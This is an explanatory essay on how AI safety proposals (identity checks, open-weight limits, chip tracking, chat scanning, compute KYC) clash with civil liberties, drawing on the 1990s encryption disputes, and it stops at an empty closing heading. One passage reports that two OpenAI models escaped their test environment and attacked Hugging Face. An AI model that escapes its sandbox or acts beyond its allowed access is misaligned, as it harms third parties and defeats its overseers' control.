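# AI safety proposals and civil liberties: disputes over identity checks, open-weight models, chip tracking and chat scanning

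## The four proposals and the organizations on each side

Several proposals for making artificial intelligence (AI) safer would identify its users or monitor what they do with it. Organizations that defend privacy and free expression oppose many of these proposals and support a few. A case from Canada illustrates most of the conflict. In June 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, banned a user's account and did not tell the police. The account had belonged to the alleged shooter in one of Canada's deadliest mass shootings, which took place the following February at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the community for not alerting law enforcement (Michigan Public, 2026). Families of seven victims sued that month. By September, students, teachers and others who had been present had filed thirty more complaints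 (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The province then sued too, and its attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

Marple, who runs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, wants lawmakers to make chatbot companies file suspicious-activity reports, much as banks do for transactions that may be linked to crime. The New York Times' *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) covered both that idea and the doubts of Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil-liberties advocate, who thought more reports might overwhelm the police. The law professor Geist (2026) worried instead that making companies liable for what people type in private encourages them to watch everybody more closely. Companies probably could not avoid this,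 because they would have to look through harmless users' conversations to find the dangerous users they must report.

Disputes between a safety side and a civil-liberties side now occur across AI policy. The safety side includes researchers, campaigners, companies and government officials who support the proposed measures as a way to reduce serious harm from AI. The civil-liberties side consists of organizations that defend privacy, anonymity and free expression. The measures apply to four things: the people who use AI, the trained models, the chips that models run on, and the conversations people have with models or with one another.

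### Anonymity, confidentiality, encryption and weights

A person is anonymous when others can see what she says but cannot tell who she is, as with an unsigned leaflet. Confidentiality applies when someone does know, as a doctor knows who the patient is and what the patient said, and has a duty not to pass it on. Confidentiality therefore depends on someone keeping a promise, or on a law that makes them keep it, while anonymity depends on nobody having the name.

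Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Ordinary web encryption protects a message on its way to a company's servers, where the company unscrambles it. With end-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use, only the people communicating hold the keys, so the service carrying the message cannot read it or give the police a readable copy. Mainstream chatbots do not work this way, because the company's own computers are the other party to the conversation and the model needs readable text to answer. At best, a chatbot user can rely on the company to keep what it can read confidential. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for the kind of privacy people get from a therapist, lawyer or doctor. Futurism contrasted his remark with OpenAI's admission that it passes some conversations to the police.

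A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it behaves. They are set during training and stored in files. Anyone who has the files can run the model on their own machines, where nobody checks their identity or reads what they ask. They can also alter the model, for instance by training it not to refuse requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and gives people access through accounts.

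### Where misuse could be stopped

Safety proposals try to control people, rather than have developers build models without dangerous abilities, mostly because those abilities are also useful. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that an AI agent able to find unknown flaws in software helps whoever controls it, whether defenders or attackers. Removing that ability would take it away from both. The remaining option is to control who gets the ability and what they do with it, which is easiest where access depends on one or a few companies. A handful of companies design the most advanced chips. A developer alone holds a model's weights until it publishes them. Users of a closed model need an account, and everything they type passes through the company's servers.

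These controls depend on one another. Once a model's weights are public, account checks and chat monitoring don't cover anyone who runs a private copy, so safety advocates may gain little from identity checks if they fail to get open weights restricted.

*Users.* Some proposals would put a know-your-customer rule on companies that rent out computing power, requiring them to establish who a customer is before serving them, as banks must. Others would make chatbot companies verify identity, usually with a government document and a photograph of the face, or carry out age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already asks a small number of users with flagged accounts for a passport or licence scan, a selfie and a facial-geometry template, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government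 ID for some users* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organization, objects that collections of such documents attract hackers. In opposing one age-check bill, it also argued that such checks could tie every chatbot conversation to a verified name.

The proposal on open-weight models would stop developers from publishing the weights of the most capable models, or require a test or licence first. Nobody can recall weights after release. At the hearing where Meserole testified, the chair, Representative Andy Ogles, warned that a foreign lab could copy an American model, strip out its safeguards and release something that helps people build biological weapons (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Opponents ask how much danger a release adds beyond what people could already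 do with other tools, known as its marginal risk. They also regard publishing software as speech, and American law strongly disfavors prior restraint, a government ban or licence requirement that applies before publication.

*Chips.* Bills in the US Congress would require location verification for advanced AI chips, so that smugglers could not move them undetected to countries under export controls. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a version in which servers at known locations send a signal to a chip and time the reply to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that attackers could exploit the mechanism. Tech Policy Press published the related complaint that a worldwide record of chip locations might reveal sensitive sites instead of protecting them.

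*Conversations.* Companies could search chats or private messages for signs of planned violence, child abuse or weapons work, and report what they find. At OpenAI, reviewers read the conversations of users who seem to be planning harm, and the company reports those that show "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. Services can't read end-to-end encrypted messages, so they would need client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device before it is encrypted. Critics object that scanners mistakenly flag innocent people, and that a scanner built for one purpose will later be used for others.

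### The civil-liberties side

EFF, funded mostly by small donors, has defended the users of technology in court and in policy debates since 1990. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, EFF's written testimony to the same House hearing, Guariglia (2026) reported that it had more than 30,000 members and got under five percent of its funding from corporations. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), founded in 1920, defends constitutional rights of every kind, often by suing the government. Two Washington organizations founded in 1994, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), concentrate on internet law and policy. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a Brussels network of digital-rights groups from across Europe. Access Now started in 2009 by helping Iranian protesters stay online and now works worldwide. Fight for the Future focuses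 more on campaigning and leads a coalition of over 90 human-rights, reproductive-justice and LGBTQ organizations against online identity checks, according to its *A Trojan Horse for Universal ID Checks* (2026).

These organizations tend to argue from past cases in which governments obtained a surveillance power for a narrow purpose and then used it for something else. Guariglia's testimony cites Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a law for spying on foreigners abroad, under which the FBI has searched the communications of at least several thousand Americans without a warrant. It also cites EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting a software flaw. The National Security Agency kept the flaw secret for its own spying, and hostile parties ended up using it. In a shorter statement to the committee, Guariglia added that privacy used to rest largely on the effort surveillance required,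 since watching someone took hundreds of employees and hangars full of paper, and that AI removes much of that effort. If this is right, a store of passport scans or chat logs is more dangerous today than it would have been twenty years ago, because any later government can read through it.

A weakness of this argument is that it lists powers that expanded but doesn't count those that didn't. The record of past surveillance also provides no evidence of how bad an unprecedented attack would be.

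The organizations also disagree about how far to regulate AI companies. Guariglia testified that limits on which models companies may release are neither appropriate nor necessary. Later that month, EFF acknowledged that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI might eventually justify limited, evenhanded regulation. The ACLU seems more willing to regulate. It opposed a bill that would let firms seek waivers from financial rules for AI experiments, saying companies should not be free to use Americans as guinea pigs (ACLU, 2026). EPIC has gone further, helping the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay write a model bill on chatbot safety, a version of which members of Congress have introduced (EPIC, 2026).

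### The safety side

The Center for AI Safety, founded in 2022, aims to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, aims to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies generally. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has studied the dangers of smarter-than-human AI for over two decades and now campaigns to stop its development. The Frontier Model Forum, which Meserole directs, develops safety practices and shares threat information among its six member companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

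Safety arguments usually start from harms that are improbable but enormous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure would remove a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. It would save an average of a thousand lives a year, even though in about 99 decades out of 100 nobody would see any benefit. A lack of past victims therefore doesn't refute the argument. But the estimate depends on the one-in-a-thousand chance, which nobody can work out from past frequencies. If the chance were one in a million, the measure would save an average of one life a year, which may not justify making everyone show a passport.

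Some of the safety case rests on harms already reported. Meserole testified that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents for tasks ranging from reconnaissance to data theft, and that fairly unskilled criminals have sold ransomware written by AI. EFF does not deny that AI causes harm, but *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026) says the most immediate concerns are current biased automated decisions, not "sci-fi scenarios".

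Campaigners on the safety side mostly want government to set binding standards and require independent audits. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies fund, has a policy against lobbying and stresses voluntary information-sharing. Identity checks and chat scanning address people who misuse a model, but some safety researchers worry more about models that act on their own. *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026) recounts how two OpenAI models got past the restrictions on their test environment during tests in 2026, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. Checking customers' identities would not have prevented this. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) attributes such breaches to developers who skipped basic precautions and monitored their systems badly during testing. EFF therefore supports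 more monitoring by AI companies, provided they monitor their models rather than their users.

### Parties whose interests overlap with either side

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes location verification with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The slogan resembles the language of privacy groups, but Nvidia also has a commercial interest in selling chips. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm replies in its explainer, *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill it supports does not require any of these and rules them out.

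AI companies have taken both sides, sometimes in the same year. Anthropic collects identity documents from some of its users. It also refused to let the Pentagon use its models to spy on Americans, and EFF backed it in court when the government retaliated. Respect for users' privacy and concern for its own image would both have given OpenAI a reason not to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge account. The families' lawsuits allege that image was the real motive. According to the complaint quoted by Global News, warning the police once would have obliged the company to keep doing it, with a "dedicated law-enforcement referral team".

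Child-protection groups often support age checks and message scanning, which Fight for the Future opposes, but one of them, Fairplay, wrote a bill with the privacy group EPIC. National-security officials and their allies in Congress want to know where chips are and worry about Chinese open-weight models. Not all of them want fewer open models, though; Ogles asked for capable American ones that the rest of the world could build on. Support from national-security officials and their allies makes a safety measure more likely to pass, but it also makes the measure harder for civil-liberties groups to trust, because they have spent decades fighting surveillance by the security agencies.

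### Telling factual from value disagreements

A disagreement is factual if a finding that both sides accepted would settle it, and about values if it would remain even when they agreed on all the facts. Readers can tell the two apart by asking whether anybody would change position if such a finding came in.

Kolas argues that identity checks create stores of data for hackers to target. Kolas also argues that even a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that can show a user is an adult and reveal nothing else, does not remove the problem, because somebody still had to check an identity document earlier. This is a factual claim that investigators could test by comparing thefts from services that delete documents immediately with thefts from services that keep them. A clear enough result ought to change people's minds.

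Even if no identity document ever leaked, Fight for the Future would still object to "the death of online anonymity", because adults would still have to identify themselves before asking a chatbot a question. A parent who thinks keeping children away from harmful chatbots justifies that requirement would still want the check. They disagree about how much anonymity is worth, so the number of breaches would not settle the dispute.

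The test has a practical limit, because governments may have to decide before some factual questions are answered, such as whether police powers over chat logs will spread or whether a released model will one day help to kill a great many people. Legal claims also need separate handling. Yahoo's security chief, Zadig, told The New York Times that compulsory reporting might turn companies into agents of the government and make their investigations unreasonable searches under the US Constitution. A court could rule on that, but people would still disagree about whether the law ought to be that way.

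## The encryption disputes of the 1990s

Lawyers and engineers worked out many of the arguments in today's AI disputes during the 1990s, when the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption. Americans could encrypt whatever they liked within the country, but the government classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Putting free encryption software on the internet required a licence too, since foreigners could download it. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the cryptographer Matt Blaze (2011) recalled that the government made clear it would never license encryption it could not break. This discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their products at all.

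### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it and agreed to buy many of the devices. The government announced the system, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. Companies that used it could offer strong encryption and still export freely.

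Clipper relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a session key, a secret number used only for that call. Each chip also had a permanent unit key, which the government could reconstruct from two shares held by separate agencies. Before the conversation began, the chips exchanged a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. It contained the sending chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted with that chip's unit key, and a 16-bit checksum that let the receiver detect errors. Another key, common to all the chips, encrypted the whole block.

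Police carrying out a wiretap would record the call along with its LEAF. They would unlock the LEAF with the common key, read the serial number and take it to the two agencies. Each agency would return a share of the unit key. Police would combine the shares to unlock the session key, then use that to decrypt the call. Anyone without access to the agencies' database would still face strong encryption.

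All this depended on nobody being able to use the chip without sending a genuine LEAF, so the receiving chip checked the LEAF before decrypting anything. In 1994 Blaze, then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested this check on Tessera, an NSA-supplied computer card with a closely related chip. The receiving chip could not verify the serial number or the encrypted session key because it did not have the other chip's unit key. It could only test the 16-bit checksum, which a made-up block would pass about once in 65,536 tries. A sender's computer could try blocks on its own chip until one passed, then send that one. The message would still go out under full-strength encryption, but police who intercepted it would get nothing from the LEAF.

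In a 1994 article that EFF archived, an AT&T spokesman replied that Clipper telephones were different because they produced the LEAF in real time and gave the user no way to get at it. The government's standards agency maintained that Clipper had met its basic goal of secure communication that police could still lawfully tap, and stressed that the scheme was voluntary (NIST 1994). Ordinary callers would probably never have bothered to cheat, but the people the police wanted to hear had the most reason to do so.

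Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw. Critics asked why criminals would choose a phone the government had announced it could tap. The database of unit keys would have attracted spies and thieves. Clipper also required a special chip just as ordinary software was becoming able to encrypt at almost no cost, and only AT&T made a full product with it. Officials revived the idea as "key recovery" but gave up in 2000. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) attributes that retreat to pressure from industry during the dotcom boom and resistance from some US allies, and like Blaze does not mainly credit privacy campaigners.

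### Source code as speech

The export rules led to a separate fight in the courts. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining its method and a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him he would need a licence for all three, and exempted the paper only after he sued in 1995. The government then moved licensing to the Commerce Department, whose rules allowed anyone to print encryption code in a book but required a licence to put the same code online. Officials decided case by case whether publication suited national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide unless they referred the application to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

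In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held, two to one, that these rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Programmers write and read source code, which other software translates into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code differs from other writing because it can control a computer. The majority objected that the same reasoning would let the government license speech itself once computers obeyed spoken commands.

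The holding was narrower than the slogan "code is speech". "We do not hold that all software is expressive," the majority wrote. The rules failed because they applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked safeguards such as firm deadlines and court review. The majority expressed no opinion on object code. It also noted that the government had not tried to prove the direct, immediate and irreparable damage that can justify a prior restraint on security grounds. Judge Nelson, dissenting, argued that exporting encryption code is more like shipping a tool than publishing an article, because most people want the code for encrypting things and very few want to read it. Judge Bright joined the majority but acknowledged the validity of Nelson's view.

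The opinion lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so it binds no court today. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge instead, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. McCullagh (2003), in *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*, reported that a government lawyer promised in 2002 not to prosecute cryptographers doing legitimate research, and that the judge dismissed the suit the following year. Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government had kept changing the rules to derail the case.

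Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper but would need a licence to export an electronic copy containing the controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh the interest in speech. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural". The court did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the amended rules.

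The Ninth Circuit was the only US circuit court to declare the export controls unconstitutional, and it withdrew that opinion. People often remember these cases as a bigger victory than they were. Abelson and colleagues, for example, wrote that circuit courts, in the plural, had declared the controls unconstitutional.

A newer case suggests that First Amendment protection for code may have limits. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, challenged a New Jersey law against giving such files to people without a firearms manufacturer's licence or registration. In February 2026 the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" (quoted by the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, 2026), and suggested that writing such code might be no more expressive than building a car engine. Other code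 can be protected, but the court found that the company's complaint had not shown that its files were. In August Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech.

### The technical case against built-in access

Officials returned to the subject in the mid-2010s. James Comey, the FBI director, wanted companies to design a "front door" into their products that police could use with a court order. David Cameron, Britain's prime minister, said the country should not allow any means of communication that the government could not read even with a warrant. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze, replied with *Keys under doormats*. Most of them had studied key escrow together in 1997.

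Their argument starts from the fact that reading encrypted messages on demand requires somebody to hold a long-lasting key. Secure services had instead been moving towards forward secrecy, which means discarding each key right after use. A thief who breaks into such a service cannot decrypt messages recorded before the break-in, whereas one who steals an escrowed key can read everything ever sent under it. Many systems also use the same key to confirm that nobody has altered a message, so the thief could forge messages too.

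Somebody then has to guard the lasting keys. Engineers normally keep very valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but both precautions are impractical when police want access quickly. The access feature would also have to work in products from hundreds of thousands of developers. Every added feature can interact with others to create new flaws, which are harder to test for when police use the feature secretly. Finally, if the United States and Britain could demand access, China could as well, and nobody had proposed a way to decide which governments should qualify.

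Abelson and colleagues could point to real failures in systems built for wiretapping. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown parties used the lawful-access system in a Vodafone telephone switch to wiretap 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. When the NSA examined switches built to meet government wiretapping requirements, it found security problems in every one submitted.

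These cases show that intruders can get into access systems, but not how often they would, and the paper does not compare the damage with the benefit of solving crimes through such access. There was no detailed government design to examine, and the paper called on officials to produce one. A design that withstood years of expert attack would answer much of the paper's argument, but people would still disagree about which governments to trust with it.

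### How the officials' warnings held up

In 1992 an FBI unit wrongly predicted that within three years no more than 40 percent of wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. Blaze cited federal figures showing that police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. He explained that investigators had adapted, since a readable copy of a message usually exists on a computer somewhere.

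Some of the warnings had a basis. Blaze also wrote that encryption is highly effective against wholesale interception, as opposed to the tapping of a particular suspect. A State Department official had told the Bernstein court that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets hide from the United States, and domestic wiretap figures cannot show whether that happened. The figures also leave out cases in which investigators never sought a wiretap because they expected to hear nothing useful, and the 2010 figures predate default end-to-end encryption in the most popular messaging apps. Even the 1996 National Academy of Sciences study that Abelson and colleagues cite in their favor concluded only that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages "on balance".

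If police have to hack a suspect's device to get messages from it, the government gains a reason to keep software flaws secret, as the NSA did with the flaw that EternalBlue exploited.

### What carries over to AI

Among the AI proposals, requiring a licence to publish is the closest parallel to the 1990s encryption rules. EFF invoked the 1990s cases in 2026 against export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But a legislature could write a licensing law with clear criteria, a short deadline and quick court review, which would meet much of the Ninth Circuit's objection. Whether model weights count as speech is also disputed. An article in Lawfare argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights are only instructions for machines. On that view, weights resemble object code, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether object code counts as speech.

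Licensing also affects what companies that need a license are willing to say in public. The Ninth Circuit cited a report that software vendors had reason to keep quiet about their dissatisfaction with the export rules, because they were at the mercy of the officials who administered those rules. An AI developer waiting for permission to release a model would be in much the same position.

Clipper is a less reliable guide to hardware rules, including the chip-tracking proposals whose opponents cite it. It failed partly because software could do the same job for almost nothing, whereas advanced AI chips have no free substitute. The comparison does apply to how the government promoted Clipper. The scheme was voluntary, but companies that refused it could not freely export strong encryption, and a government that controls AI chip exports can apply similar pressure.

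The distrust of whoever holds the keys also extends to whoever stores identity documents and chat logs. But a company can delete a passport scan after checking it, while an escrowed key is useful only if somebody keeps it.

Encryption hides what people do, but police who cannot read a message can still search a phone or question a witness. The worst fear about advanced AI is instead that it will let somebody do what they otherwise could not, such as build a biological weapon, and detective work afterwards would not undo the attack. The FBI's failed forecast is therefore weak evidence about AI. The American rule against prior restraint might still protect the publication of AI models. A published model causes an attack only if somebody later uses it for one, so even a grave danger might not count as the direct and immediate damage that the government must prove to block publication.

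## Identifying customers who rent computing power, 2019 to 2026

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what governments would have to do if technology let one person destroy a city, so that they had to stop every attempt. His answer was surveillance of almost everyone, although he stopped short of recommending it. Proposals to check the customers of cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, are much milder. Like that surveillance, they are meant to prevent disasters, whereas police mostly work on crimes that have already happened. They also raise a smaller version of the same problem, because a government looking for a few dangerous people has to collect information about many others.

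### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main example is an imaginary history in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass are enough to make a nuclear weapon. No government could have kept that secret for long or taken the ingredients out of circulation. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

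Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first becomes much better at policing and at cooperation between states. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He thinks the present world is vulnerable because states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, nothing reliably makes states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

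He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that last group, which would be over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Police who caught 99 percent of them in time would still miss more than 80, and the threat of prison would not deter people who don't care what happens to them.

A state facing such a technology would therefore have to intercept almost everyone who started preparing an attack. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, around their neck. Software would classify what the wearer was doing and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. He estimated that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than one percent of its economic output.

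The most serious danger, which Bostrom himself names, is that such a system could help a despotic regime protect itself from rebellion. His sketch includes close oversight of the officers, but whoever controls the state also controls the overseers, and anyone organizing to restore the old limits would be wearing a surveillance tag. Such a tyranny might last indefinitely, making it comparable to the disasters the system was built to prevent. The paper does not weigh the two dangers against each other, and Bostrom writes that it offers no overall judgment. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what a general ability to survive a black ball would require.

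The argument also depends on uncertain facts. Very few people have ever tried to kill on that scale, so one in a million is a guess. Constant surveillance might also radicalize people who would otherwise have been harmless. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Watching citizens does little about threats from governments, and he concedes that stronger control at home could worsen conflicts between states.

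Bostrom presumes that even people highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept a lot more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. He may be right, but that necessity is hard to establish in advance. In some of his scenarios, the surveillance system has to exist before anyone invents the dangerous technology, so citizens would have to accept the surveillance before there was proof they needed it.

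Bostrom suggests a much narrower approach for particular technologies. Instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes DNA, a government could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, and only their customers would then come under scrutiny. Governments could do something similar with AI, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips and many developers rent them.

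### A threshold for the largest customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to apply KYC rules. The scheme would focus on customers whose computing use exceeded a threshold, set high enough to cover developers of the most capable models but exempt most others. Providers would have to identify these customers, keep records on them and report any that were high-risk. The government would write the detailed requirements with the industry's help, so the effect on privacy would depend heavily on what officials counted as high risk and what they wanted in the records.

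A provider could tell when the threshold might apply without looking at a customer's data. It already knows from its billing records how many chips the customer rented and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours rented and the speed of each chip gives the most computing the customer could have done.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An H100, a leading Nvidia chip at the time, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, so a training run of that size would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million. A customer who wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 32,000 chips running continuously.

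A university laboratory that rented eight chips continuously for a year would use about 70,000 chip-hours, a thousandth of the threshold. Somebody renting a server for a website would also fall far below it. A rule at this level would affect few customers, nearly all of them companies that had negotiated contracts under their own names, so it would reduce anonymity very little.

Keeping the rule at this level would be harder. Suppose better training methods let developers reach the same ability with a hundredth of the computing. The dangerous run would then cost $1.4 million and fall below a threshold of 10²⁶. Egan and Heim call for a "dynamic" threshold, which officials could lower to keep up, but each reduction would bring in smaller companies and eventually university departments. Even a fixed threshold would cover more customers as chips became cheaper. Similarly, American banks have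 had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the 1970s, and inflation has steadily brought transactions of smaller real value under that rule.

Developers might also divide a project among several providers so that none of them saw a total above the threshold. Providers could prevent this by pooling their records, but this would create a larger store of customer data.

The threshold also leaves out the people Bostrom worried about most, because an individual needs to rent only a few chips to misuse an open-weight model. Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme would not address every AI risk. The government would learn from it which organizations were building the most capable models and could then ask them for safeguards. Finding individual misusers would require checks on much smaller customers, and those checks raise serious civil-liberties objections.

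### The 2024 Commerce Department proposal

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed customer checks that included small customers. The proposal was based on an executive order that President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, to address foreign hackers who rented American servers to carry out attacks. A hacker can work from one cheap server, so checks that applied only above a computing threshold would have missed such attacks.

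The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a rule for providers of "Infrastructure as a Service" in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The term covers renting out basic computing resources such as servers and storage, whether or not the customer uses them for AI. The rule would have required each American provider to have a written program to identify its customers and verify their identities. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024), the program would have had to cover current and prospective customers and their beneficial owners, the people who own or control a customer. The 2021 order had listed the kinds of records required, including names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses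 from which customers accessed their accounts.

A second part of the proposal, which came from Biden's 2023 order, would have required providers to report certain transactions involving large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. This resembled what Egan and Heim had proposed. The identification duty was far wider, because it applied even to a foreign customer renting a single server.

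As written, the rule required documents only from foreigners. The law firm Crowell explained in *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* that providers would have to keep track of all customers' identities and verify those of the foreign ones. But a provider cannot tell from an account whether the person behind it is foreign, and foreign hackers have a reason to say they are American.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are foreign, and that ten of the foreigners are hackers posing as Americans. If the provider asked for documents only from the 990 customers who say they are foreign, it would find none of the hackers. To find them, it would have to check all 99,010 customers who say they are American, 99,000 of whom are telling the truth. It could look for weaker signs, such as a foreign payment card or internet address, but hackers can avoid these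 by buying a stolen American card and routing their traffic through a computer in the United States.

Providers would have had to choose between an identity check that missed the most determined hackers and one that asked nearly everyone for proof. The government could penalize them for failing to identify a foreign customer but not for inconveniencing an American, so many might have asked for too much proof.

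People also rent servers to run websites, private messaging services and tools for getting around censorship. A dissident abroad who published through an American provider would have had to trust it with her name and trust that no thief or hostile government would get the file. Hackers could have used stolen identities, which gives some reason to doubt that the checks would have stopped many of them. Even if their effectiveness were known, people would still have to decide, based on their values, how much protection from hackers would justify exposing that dissident.

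The department took comments until April 29, 2024, but had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump then revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the basis for requiring reports on AI training. The identification duty could have gone ahead because it rested on an earlier order of Trump's own, but the government's next customer checks came through export controls instead.

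### Congress and rented chips

In December 2024, five senators tried a broader approach with S.5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Four of them had published an outline that April asking companies that sold or rented large amounts of AI hardware to vet their customers, especially foreign ones. According to a summary from Senator Hassan's office, the bill gave officials 90 days to review an advanced model's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The encryption rules of the 1990s had also allowed officials 90 days, but S.5616 added a presumption that they would approve the model. The sponsors introduced the bill on December 19, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee that day. It lapsed when that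 Congress ended two weeks later.

Lawmakers had more success with the narrower problem of Chinese companies renting chips they could not buy. American export controls stopped these companies from buying the most advanced chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security did not regard renting out computing power as an export, so they could legally use the same chips in somebody else's data center. By August 2026 the bureau was studying how Chinese AI companies did this outside China. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the review to Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose release had drawn attention to this gap in the controls.

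On January 12, 2026, the House passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to controlled items and punish violations. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explained that the department could do so only after finding that use of the item might seriously harm American security or foreign policy. Because the bill mainly gives the department authority to write rules, its effect on ordinary customers would depend on those rules, which could resemble Egan and Heim's threshold or the 2024 proposal. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and had not become law by mid-November. A Senate companion, S.3519, had the support of groups such as FDD Action, which argued that adversaries should not be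 able to use the cloud to access technology they are barred from buying.

A second House bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse of their services. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026. Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting makes it harder to argue that companies are carrying out searches for the government. It also leaves each company to decide what looks suspicious, and customers might never learn that they were reported.

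### The November 2026 rule

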